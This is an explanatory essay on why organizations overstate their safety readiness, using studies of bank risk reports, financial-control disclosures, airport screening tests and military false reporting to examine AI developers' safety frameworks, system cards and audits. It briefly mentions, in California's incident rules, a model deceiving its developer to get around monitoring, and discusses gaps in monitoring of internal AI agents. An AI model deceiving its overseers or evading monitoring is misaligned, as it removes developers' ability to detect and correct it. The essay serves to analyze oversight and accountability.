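# Why organizations overstate their own safety readiness and how AI developers could avoid it

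## What does it mean to overstate safety readiness?

Organizations that run hazardous technology regularly tell managers, regulators, customers or the public how well prepared they are for trouble. These organizations include airlines, hospitals, chemical plants and companies that develop advanced AI. *Safety readiness* is how well an organization could in fact prevent, detect and handle the accidents or misuse it says it is prepared for. A *readiness report* is any statement, internal or public, of how prepared an organization is or whether it follows its own safety rules, from a 200-page document to a green square on a manager's dashboard.

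An *overstatement* is a readiness report that claims more than the facts support, whether or not anyone lied. The remedy still depends on whether someone lied, because the threat of a fine may deter a liar but does little about an engineer who trusts a broken dashboard. Finding either kind of overstatement requires comparing the report with an *independent check*, a measurement of the same thing by someone who gains nothing from a good result.

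### Having a plan, following it, and the plan working

An office building can have an evacuation plan, and its staff can follow it by holding a drill every quarter and signing a log each time. People may still die in a real fire if a stairwell door jams when a crowd pushes against it. The log is good evidence that the staff hold drills, but it says little about whether the door will open. An owner who offers the log as proof that the building is safe has overstated its readiness, even if every signature is genuine.

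AI developers' reports have the same gap. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by the state's AI safety law SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety plan. Each developer must also describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but the developer itself judges whether the plan works.

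Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to examine whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy specifies that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would therefore be evidence that Anthropic followed its plan, but little evidence that the safeguards can stop a determined attacker.

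Sometimes a failure to follow the plan also affects whether the plan works. On its policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found in a self-review in October 2024. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it try a task many times and keeping the best answer. Tests without these techniques can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic, again assessing itself, judged the risk of a large miss to be low.

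### Four forms of overstatement

Suppose a fictional AI developer, Larkfield, releases a model with this readiness report: "We tested all our safeguards before release, and our monitoring covers 98% of model activity." Larkfield has twelve safeguards. Its models handle 10 million sessions a day, made up of 6 million customer conversations and 4 million internal tasks for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own). The report's two claims could overstate Larkfield's readiness in four ways.

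The report's claims could be *false statements*. In that case, nobody tested two of the twelve safeguards, the monitor reads only 7 million sessions, and the executive who signed the report knew this. To find out, an outsider would need a dated test result for each safeguard and the monitor's raw logs to recount the sessions. A summary from Larkfield would not be enough, because anyone willing to falsify the report could also falsify the summary.

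A *selective statement* is true but leaves out unfavorable results. Larkfield did test all twelve safeguards, but four failed. The monitor does read 98% of sessions, but it flagged 15 of the 100 harmful ones that engineers planted as a test. Larkfield left both results out. Checking the published claims would never expose the omissions, because the claims are correct. An outsider needs the unpublished results, and also a list of planned tests written before testing began, to tell whether any results are missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside examination of AI companies, notes that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

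Another way to overstate readiness is to choose a *convenient definition or denominator*. Suppose the monitor reads 5.88 million customer conversations and none of the internal agents' work. That is 98% of the 6 million customer conversations, but only 59% of all 10 million sessions. If Larkfield defines "model activity" as customer conversations, perhaps in a footnote, the 98% claim becomes true. "Tested" can likewise be defined loosely enough to include a safeguard that someone once switched on to see if it ran. To assess such claims, an outsider needs the definitions and a count of whatever they exclude.

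Overstatement through narrow definitions is the hardest form to judge, because such definitions are often reasonable. A company worried about misuse by customers has good reason to count only customer conversations. It overstates its readiness when readers will take its words more broadly and the excluded part matters to the risk. AI companies already face disputes of this kind. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such commitments, Gallagher says xAI had ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK, then released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher's claim that xAI ignored its rule is an allegation, not a finding.

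Finally, Larkfield could have made a *sincere mistake*. Its dashboard counts a session as monitored once it enters the monitor's queue, but the queue overflows and the software discards a third of the sessions unread. The dashboard shows 98% when the real figure is about 65%, and everyone who signed the report believed the dashboard. Interviews and internal documents would not reveal the error because they would reflect the same belief. Sending known test sessions through the system and counting how many the monitor reads would reveal it.

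From outside, a sincere mistake and a knowingly false statement look identical, since in both the published figure is 98% and the true one is lower. An investigator needs emails, minutes and interviews to establish what people knew. The difference matters legally in California, which forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's own safety plan. The word "misleading" could cover selective statements and convenient definitions. The law exempts statements that were both in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that made a sincere mistake after dismissing repeated signs of a faulty dashboard might not qualify.

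### What AI developers report, and to whom

The central document is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares 12 frameworks. All 12 include safeguards on release and some form of accountability. Nine set *capability thresholds*, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

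One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

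Most thresholds are descriptions in words, so someone has to decide whether a model has reached one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, calls this decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Company insiders make it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group first reviews one internal report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The rules also change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the rules was under way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer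 2026* found that the leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

A *system card* is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the time they deploy a new model, and they can include these in the system card. Anthropic also issues risk reports every three to six months that assess the overall danger from its models. Less formal statements also count as readiness reports, such as *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 web post on how it contains and monitors its models.

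Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An analysis by the California Assembly describes these summaries as confidential. The office also receives notice of "critical safety incidents". According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The notice must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. Developers also make some incidents public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported one such batch in September.

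In every case the developer writes the document, and an outsider can check only part of it.

| Document | Who receives it | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | The public | The wording and any changes to it, but not whether staff follow it |
| System card | The public | How the released model behaves, but not the test conditions or any results left out |
| Risk report (Anthropic) | The board and at least 200 employees in full; the public with redactions | The reasoning, and whatever evidence survives redaction |
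| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| Notice of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only what the developer or someone else also makes public |

Two further instruments are meant to close these gaps. One is the *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can simply list tests and results, but whoever writes a safety case has to argue from the results to the conclusion, so a reader can see which step lacks support. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star", which the company is working towards but does not yet have.

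In a *third-party audit*, an outside body with access to non-public information examines a developer's safety claims and practices. This work can involve verification and evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues treat as separate tasks. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as that Larkfield's monitor reads 98% of sessions. Evaluation means measuring the systems and practices themselves, including how many harmful sessions the monitor catches. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where they could rule out significant deception as well as error. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

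### Why a bad report can stand for years

If Larkfield exaggerates how well its model writes software, customers find out quickly because they use what it produces. Exaggerated safety readiness is harder to notice, because readiness is tested mainly in serious accidents, which are rare.

A few years without an accident are weak evidence that a safety report is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield's report implies a 1-in-500 chance of a serious accident each year, and the true chance is 1 in 50. If the report is right, the chance of five years without an accident is 99%. If it is wrong, the chance is still 90%. Each accident-free year is only about 1.02 times as likely if the report is right as if it is wrong (0.998 divided by 0.98), so it would take about 165 such years for the record to favor the report by 20 to 1. Any AI system would change long before then, and Brundage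 and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system.

The problem is worse for some safeguards than for others. People constantly try to get past the filters on public chatbots and soon expose the weak ones. Outsiders don't routinely test a developer's monitoring of its internal agents, its protection of unreleased models or its emergency plan.

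Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, would give an earlier signal, and Brundage and colleagues count learning from them among the main lessons of aviation and nuclear safety. Other industries often waited for a disaster before acting. The United States did not require drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine until a 1937 preparation of sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people. With AI, the developer is often the only one who sees a near miss. According to the California Assembly, changes to the state's bill narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. If Larkfield lost control of a model for an hour and nobody got hurt, the state might never find out.

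## How far do reports depart from the truth when someone checks?

After a disaster, investigators often find that the organization had described itself as well prepared. Such findings cannot show how common overstatement is, because inquiries cover only organizations that had disasters. Suppose ten of 1,000 chemical plants explode over a decade, and nine of the ten had overstated their readiness. We would expect this result if 900 of the 1,000 plants overstate their readiness and overstating has no bearing on explosions, but also if only 100 overstate it and those plants are 81 times as likely to explode as the rest. To tell which is true, someone has to examine the plants that did not explode.

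In a few fields, researchers and auditors have independently checked the reports of many organizations, most of which had suffered no disaster. Two of the best bodies of evidence come from finance. Finance is very different from safety engineering, but borrowers default and trades lose money often enough to test a forecast within months.

### Company reports on financial controls

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It requires managers of public companies to report each year whether their internal controls work. Internal controls are procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. A company with a "material weakness", a flaw that could let a significant error through, must disclose it. At larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion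 on the controls.

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors that went back to weak controls. Every company in the sample therefore had a weakness that an accurate control report would have disclosed. Only 32.4% disclosed one in the reports that accompanied the faulty accounts. The rest reported that their controls were effective, and the share that disclosed a weakness fell over time.

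The sample leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before it did any harm, because they never had to correct their accounts. Disclosure could therefore be more common among all companies with weak controls than in the sample, and Rice and Weber caution that their result may not apply to that wider group.

The figure also doesn't show that two thirds of the managers lied, because they may have missed a weakness that was obvious once the accounts had turned out to be wrong. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose when they needed to raise outside money, and when they paid their auditor more for work other than auditing. Companies were more likely to disclose when auditors put in more effort, or when the auditor or the management had recently changed. New managers have less reason to protect old reports, but they may also look harder. The pattern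 is consistent with both deliberate concealment and a reluctance to look for problems.

Admitting a weakness sometimes left companies worse off. Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, later studied 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News (2015). Penalties were more likely for the companies that had reported weaknesses than for those that had not, according to a release from the American Accounting Association. An earlier admission makes it hard for managers to claim that they did not know about the weakness.

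Small companies allow a different comparison because many are exempt from the auditor's check. Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares in 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Internal Controls* (2013). *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. It also estimates that misreported controls cost them $719 million in weaker operating performance, because they did not fix problems they had not reported, and that misreporting delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. Accurate reports would have brought that fall sooner, so adding the $935 million to the $719 million would exaggerate the damage. Both estimates depend on inferring the state of controls that no outsider had examined.

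*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* offers contrary evidence from companies worth less than $150 million. Serious misstatements fell more at companies that had just begun reporting on their controls without an auditor's opinion than at those already under the stricter rules. Having to write the report may have made managers examine their controls, even with nobody checking it.

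### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. In 2007 new international rules, Basel II, let banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, once a supervisor had approved each model. A bank that estimated lower risk could therefore hold less capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that took up the offer, using loan records from 2008 to 2012. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so at any moment some of a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement and others did not yet. Some firms had loans from two banks, one where the estimate affected capital and one where it did not. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year.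 For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital.

Actual defaults show that the banks' estimates were too low where they affected capital. Those estimates averaged 1.8%, while between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. Where nothing yet depended on the estimates, the same banks forecast defaults well or a little too cautiously. Their estimates averaged 2.6%, and 1.9% to 2.6% of the loans defaulted.

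The errors were largest for the loans the banks rated safest. Under the Basel formula, lowering a risk estimate slightly saves the most capital when the estimate is already low.

| Bank's estimate of yearly default risk | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital needed per €100 of unsecured lending, from the estimates | The same, from actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
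| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, since sorting loans by estimate collects the accidental underestimates in the top row. But honest errors would also make the estimates in the bottom row too high, and those were too low as well. Behn and colleagues calculated that if actual default rates had set the requirement, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans.

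The banks' interest rates suggest that somebody was pricing in risk that the reports left out. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans they reported as safer and 7.9% on the others, though these figures cover only a small part of the sample. An unforeseen recession is a poor explanation, because the gap lasted through the recovery and appeared between two estimates for the same borrower.

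Still, Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about "explicit manipulation" or "outright fraud". Estimates did not drop significantly when an existing loan moved to the new system. The additional error came from loans made after the rules changed. By 2010, estimates for those loans fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before the change. Loan officers may have stopped entering unfavorable impressions into the models, such as doubts about a firm's management. The total could then be far too low even if every number was the correct output of an approved model.

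Each day a bank states the "value at risk" from its trading, a loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the figure is right, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter, however risky the trades are. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, so the models would have passed a check of the average alone. But the rate was 0.09 a quarter before 2007, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

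A crisis surprises honest forecasters too, so the timing alone is weak evidence of dishonesty. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. Risk figures proved too low more often when a bank had less capital and so more need of a low figure. When a bank's capital ratio was one standard deviation lower (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

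Bad models could explain both the breaches and the low capital at those banks, so Begley and colleagues used a quirk of the rules to separate bad models from bad incentives. Regulators step up scrutiny and capital demands once a bank has five breaches in a year, so a bank just past that line has less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. This is good but not conclusive evidence that incentives matter, since a bank with five breaches may have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four. But the link between low capital and breaches held in a test that accounted for each bank's earlier breaches.

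The check was probably too lenient. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many banks compared their forecasts with profit figures that included fees and commissions. Steady fee income can offset a trading loss and so hide a fault in the forecasting model.

### Covert tests at US airports

In spring 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) first reported the results for ABC News. Officials confirmed them to CNN, whose report WTVR published as *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). The full results are classified. Seventy tests is a small sample, but allowing for chance alone, the true failure rate was probably between about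 88% and 99%.

The department's inspector general, John Roth, rejected the defense that the testers were unusually skilled. In *TSA*, Roth (2015) told Congress that auditors with no special knowledge or training had done the testing at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results at all of them.

A 96% failure rate is terrible screening, but it is evidence of overstatement only if someone had claimed better. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had its own covert testing program, in which local role players carried prohibited items past the screeners about 6,500 times a year. An independent contractor later ran tests too, and its results indicated that TSA's figures had likely overstated how well screeners performed, according to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony for the GAO. Both sets of figures are secret, so the public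 cannot know how large any overstatement was.

In 2016 TSA was still looking for the cause. Screeners might have recognized a local role player or heard about a test in advance, without anyone falsifying a result. The contractor's tests might also have been harder. TSA also tests screeners by having X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, but GAO's *Aviation Security* found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from this program in 2013. TSA blamed some of the gaps on software problems with new machines.

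The evidence on what officials knew is mixed. TSA itself concluded that its covert-test pass rates were unreliable, which suggests it was not determined to hide the problem. But Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports Roth's statement that the 2015 results did not surprise TSA, because its internal tests had shown similar failures. TSA therefore had bad results from those tests while another of its programs was producing flattering ones.

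### Expired certifications in the US Navy

US Navy crews must earn and renew certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), another GAO testimony, reported that 37% of the certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan were expired as of June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. More than two thirds of those had been expired for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

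Congress was paying attention because 17 sailors had died in accidents at sea that year. The destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain had both been in fatal collisions. *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (The Maritime Executive, 2017) reports that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten. The Navy objected to these findings. The GAO's 37%, though, covers the whole group of ships, not just the two that crashed, and its auditors had warned about training in Japan in May 2015, before either collision.

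This is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of overstatement, because the Navy's own data showed that the certifications had expired. A crew may also keep a skill after its certification expires, or hold a current certification without having the skill. US Army officers, for example, have admitted to researchers that they certified training that never took place. The Navy certifications seem to have expired mainly because crews lacked time to train. Planned schedules gave ships based in the United States 26% of their time for training, and ships based in Japan none.

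The overstatement was in what the Navy and the Defense Department told others while the certifications lapsed. According to the Navy's manual, ships based overseas should always be ready for complex operations and keep their training at the maximum. In 2015 the department told the GAO that it had developed new schedules for all ships based overseas. Two years later, fleet officials said that the schedules for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and not in use. The department's statement may have been true, but a reader who took it to mean that crews were now getting time to train would have been wrong.

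### When organizations understate their readiness

Some organizations stand to gain from looking unprepared. A fire department that wants new engines has no reason to overstate the condition of its old ones. The Navy may have had a similar motive. It had reported low readiness for years, and by 2017 it wanted to enlarge the fleet by as much as 30%.

But Pendleton's testimony does not show that the Navy exaggerated its troubles. Between 2011 and 2016, maintenance ran past schedule on 107 of 169 surface ships, and the Navy lost 6,603 days of operations as a result. Reports of broken equipment on ships based overseas roughly doubled between 2009 and 2014, although the Navy's own crews file those reports. A test of whether an agency understates its readiness to get more money would compare what it says when asking for funds with an outside inspection of the same equipment, and this evidence contains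 no such comparison. An agency could also err in both directions, telling the legislators who fund the fleet that it is worn out and telling a commander who wants a particular ship at sea next week that the ship is ready.

Some banks in the studies did report cautiously, for a different reason. Before 2007, the trading banks' losses exceeded their risk figures only about a seventh as often as they would have if the figures had been accurate. The banks were probably reporting too much risk, though calm markets may explain part of the gap. Among the German banks, the pattern reversed for those with capital ratios above 16.7%, which did not underestimate defaults. These banks had capital to spare, so they had little to gain from a low estimate.

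### Where the gap is large

Organizations overstate more when an honest figure would hurt them now and the penalty for a wrong one is distant or uncertain. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low capital and breaches was stronger after a bank's shares had done badly, when raising money is hardest. It was also stronger when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most need the figures.

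Room for judgment matters too. Some German banks could estimate only the chance of default, while others could also estimate how much they would lose. Underreporting was much worse among loans for which banks could estimate both. More elaborate rules do not necessarily help. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) found that after a US rule change meant to capture trading risk better, underreporting rose by 50% while the risk that banks reported fell by 35%.

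By contrast, an outside benchmark seems to reduce underreporting. Behn and colleagues found less of it for the few borrowers that had a public credit rating, probably because a supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Only 0.1% of the firms had one, so this evidence is tentative. A checker who depends on the organization is a weaker restraint. The auditors' fees in Rice and Weber's sample suggest this, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested it directly.

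An AI developer deciding whether its model has reached a capability threshold is in much the same position as a German bank rating a loan. Both estimate the risk themselves, and a high estimate costs them money. That is a reason to check the developer's estimate, but we can't use the size of the banks' errors to predict the size of the developer's. Behn and colleagues could compare the banks' estimates with outcomes for tens of thousands of loans a year, while an AI developer makes only a handful of threshold decisions.

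## Why do people who know of a problem report that all is well?

Most readiness reports begin with someone close to the work, such as the loan officer who has met the borrower or the sailor who has opened up the engine. That person often learns of a problem before anyone else and has to decide whether to report it. Reporting it usually helps the organization but can hurt the person who does so.

### What honesty costs the person reporting

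At Larkfield, the fictional AI developer from earlier, an engineer must report by Friday whether a safeguard is ready. She knows it isn't. If she says so, the launch slips, her manager is annoyed and she loses her bonus, for a total loss of, say, 10 points. If she reports that the safeguard is ready, she loses nothing unless someone finds out. She would then lose 100 points, because she would probably lose her job, but she thinks the chance of exposure is only 5%. Her expected loss from the false report is therefore 5 points (5% of 100), half of what she would lose by telling the truth. The false report has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below 10%.

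This calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to other people, because that harm does not fall on the engineer. It also gives a loss three years away the same weight as one this week. Most people care more about the nearer loss, so the threat of exposure probably deters her less than the calculation suggests.

Random checks can make honesty the better choice without a harsher penalty for lying. Suppose Larkfield picks one in ten "ready" safeguards at random for someone else to test, and the test always exposes a false report. The chance of exposure rises from 5% to 14.5%, so the engineer's expected loss from lying is now 14.5, compared with 10 from admitting the fault. Checking one in 19 would make the two losses equal. Larkfield could also reduce the loss from admitting the fault. If it were 4 instead of 10, she would do better to admit the fault even without random checks. Punishing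 missed targets more severely has the opposite effect. If she lost 20 by admitting the fault, she would do better to lie until the chance of exposure reached 20%.

### When a successor takes over

Moving people between jobs can lower or raise the expected penalty for lying. If there is an even chance that any blame will fall on the engineer's successor, her expected penalty drops from 5 to 2.5. But successors have good reason to look for inherited faults and report them quickly. If hers had a 30% chance of finding this fault and tracing it to her, her expected penalty would be 30.

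*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) measured the effect at a large multinational bank's business in Argentina. Each loan officer managed the bank's relationship with a firm and also rated the firm's risk from 1 (lowest) to 5, so a bad rating reflected on the officer's own work. The bank's policy was to give each firm a new officer after about three years. At the end of an officer's second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was probably about to take over, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

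A computer also rated the firms, using their accounts and repayment records, and its ratings showed no such change, which suggests that the officers' behavior had changed rather than the firms. The officers' ratings improved even when the officer ended up keeping the firm, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change how officers rated.

The officers had reason to keep quiet. One who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. When a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. At that ratio, an officer does better by hiding bad news unless the chance of exposure is above 25% to 50%, compared with 10% in the Larkfield example. New officers suffered no career damage from bad news they reported within six months of taking over. The number of firms an officer manages is a rough measure of career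 success, but dismissals seem to have been rare, since all but one of the officers were still at the bank when the seven years of data ended.

Rotation is less useful when a successor cannot prove what the predecessor knew. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied one-year crop loans from a state-owned bank in India to farmers who had no accounts or tax records. The bank moved its officers after about three years, so loans made late in an officer's term fell due under someone else. Loans from the last six months of a term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans from the last month were 22% more likely. The officers apparently took less care over loans when nobody could prove they were to blame for a default. But they also lent less often to people with an earlier default, which was the one thing a successor could verify. An AI developer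 that rotated its safety staff would need dated test records so that successors could verify what their predecessors knew.

### More required training than days to do it

The US Army has asked its units to do more than they could and made it hard for them to say so. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 study that found company commanders had 297 days of mandatory training to fit into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general examined companies going through the deployment cycle at 16 locations and found none where the companies could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks. If commanders reported full compliance, some of their reports had to be wrong.

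Wong and Gerras, both retired officers at the Army War College, wanted to know how commanders dealt with the shortage of time. They talked with "scores" of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at another, staff officers at the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many officers at first denied false reporting, but after about 20 minutes they usually began to hint at it, and then they gave examples. When a nine-man squad had to complete an online course, its "smartest dude" took it nine times. A captain had reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if ordered to move. A colonel said that ratings of allied forces fell when a new American commander arrived and rose as the commander prepared to leave.

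The officers rarely called any of this lying. They spoke of "checking the box", "prioritizing" or "accepting prudent risk". Wong and Gerras explain this as ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer's first false signature may feel wrong, but after many more, signing feels like paperwork. Ticking a false box on a screen is also easier than lying to a commander face to face.

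Officers' main excuse for false reports was that the requirement was unreasonable or "dumb", so a false answer did no harm. One officer said that reports of casualties and combat were still prompt and accurate because everyone knew what they were for. But another said that troops left contacts with the enemy unreported to avoid making the PowerPoint slides required for each one. One captain falsified a lieutenant's distance from a bomb blast because evacuating him for a possible brain injury would have left his soldiers without a leader. Officers also disagreed about which lies were harmless. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental gunshot, while others considered that a serious breach of duty.

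Honest people are also at a greater disadvantage when everyone else is lying. One officer pointed out that a commander who truthfully reports 85% looks like a failure beside colleagues who all report 100%.

These discussions are good evidence of how false reports come about but not of how common they are, because Wong and Gerras did not choose officers at random, count how many admitted to what, or compare the reports with the facts. They pressed officers for specifics, and one person's confession can encourage others to exaggerate. But officers also had reasons to hold back, since they were admitting to misconduct. The training arithmetic does not depend on the officers' candor, and the Pentagon staff who received the reports gave a similar account. One of them said, "We don't trust our compliance data." War College researchers had already described inaccurate reporting as "rampant" in 1970.

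Wong and Gerras want senior officers to admit the problem, including their own part in it. They propose that a central authority review all the requirements together and decide which ones the Army needs. They say the Army should check minor matters by sampling or auditing, and require an officer's signature only for serious ones. Commanders should also be willing to accept a report of 85% compliance. Having fewer requirements and accepting 85% would make it easier for officers to report honestly, and sampling would make false reports more likely to be caught. Wong and Gerras did not test these remedies.

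### False reports in the US Navy

*Cannibals, Gun-deckers, and Good Idea Fairies* contains similar accounts from Navy officers interviewed by an ethics professor the Navy employed. Crews "gun-decked" maintenance logs, recording work as done when it wasn't. One cruiser could not go to help after a hurricane because its department heads had falsified the logs to show all five of the ship's divisions as ready. Before the full inspection that Congress requires every five years, officers borrowed missing equipment from other ships, often with the port commander's help.

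Some superiors punished or overruled subordinates who tried to be honest. A commodore berated his subordinates because a new communications system did not work on several aircraft. At the next meeting they all reported that it worked, though on some aircraft it could stay in contact for only four minutes. Another captain wanted to show inspectors his ship's real shortcomings, but his commodore ordered him to borrow parts instead. To be honest, the captain would then have had to defy a superior as well as do badly in the inspection. Officers said that in certain commands, people who admitted that they had not met unreasonable demands received reprimands or missed promotion.

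The professor does not say how many officers took part and notes that some commands were more honest than others. The hurricane case is the most useful of these stories because a real mission tested the ship's report.

### China's death ceilings

Chinese records of workplace deaths give better evidence than interviews of whether career incentives change the figures that a whole government reports. In 2004 China began giving each province a yearly "death ceiling", and the responsible official could be denied promotion if deaths exceeded it. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. Fisman explained the results in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association. He gave the example of a provincial leader with a ceiling of 1,300, who could report 1,300 deaths without harming his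 career but would probably never be promoted again if he reported 1,301.

Fisman and Wang found that provinces' reported deaths for the full year bunched at or just below their ceilings, with a sharp break at the ceiling. Safer workplaces would reduce deaths, but there is no reason they would produce this bunching. The figures for the first three quarters showed no break, so whatever officials did, they did it late in the year, when they could see how close they were to the ceiling.

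Some officials could have kept their numbers down honestly. An official with 1,290 deaths in early December could have closed the most dangerous mines until January. Fisman and Wang think it highly likely that officials manipulated the figures, but Fisman does not claim that deaths went unreported. He suggests that officials fudged the numbers some other way, and compares this to stories that Chicago police reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

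Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly as much as the ceilings required. We cannot tell from the break at the ceiling how much of that fall was real, because moving a few deaths out of the count each December would be enough to produce the break. Some evidence suggests that promotion rules also made work safer. Fisman and Wang's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* found that workers at politically connected Chinese firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at other firms. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. Regulators there may have stopped being lenient with connected firms, or become better at keeping those firms' deaths out of the figures.

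### Reporting what the boss already believes

A subordinate may slant a report even when nobody punishes bad news. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed how this can happen when managers judge work subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A manager wants to know a quantity, X. An employee can investigate and form an estimate, S, which becomes more accurate with effort. The manager also has a rougher estimate, B. To reward effort, the manager would like to pay according to how close S is to X, but nobody will ever learn X. So the manager rewards the employee when S is close to B, since careful work tends to bring S nearer to X and therefore nearer to B. But this also rewards the employee for guessing B and reporting something close to it.

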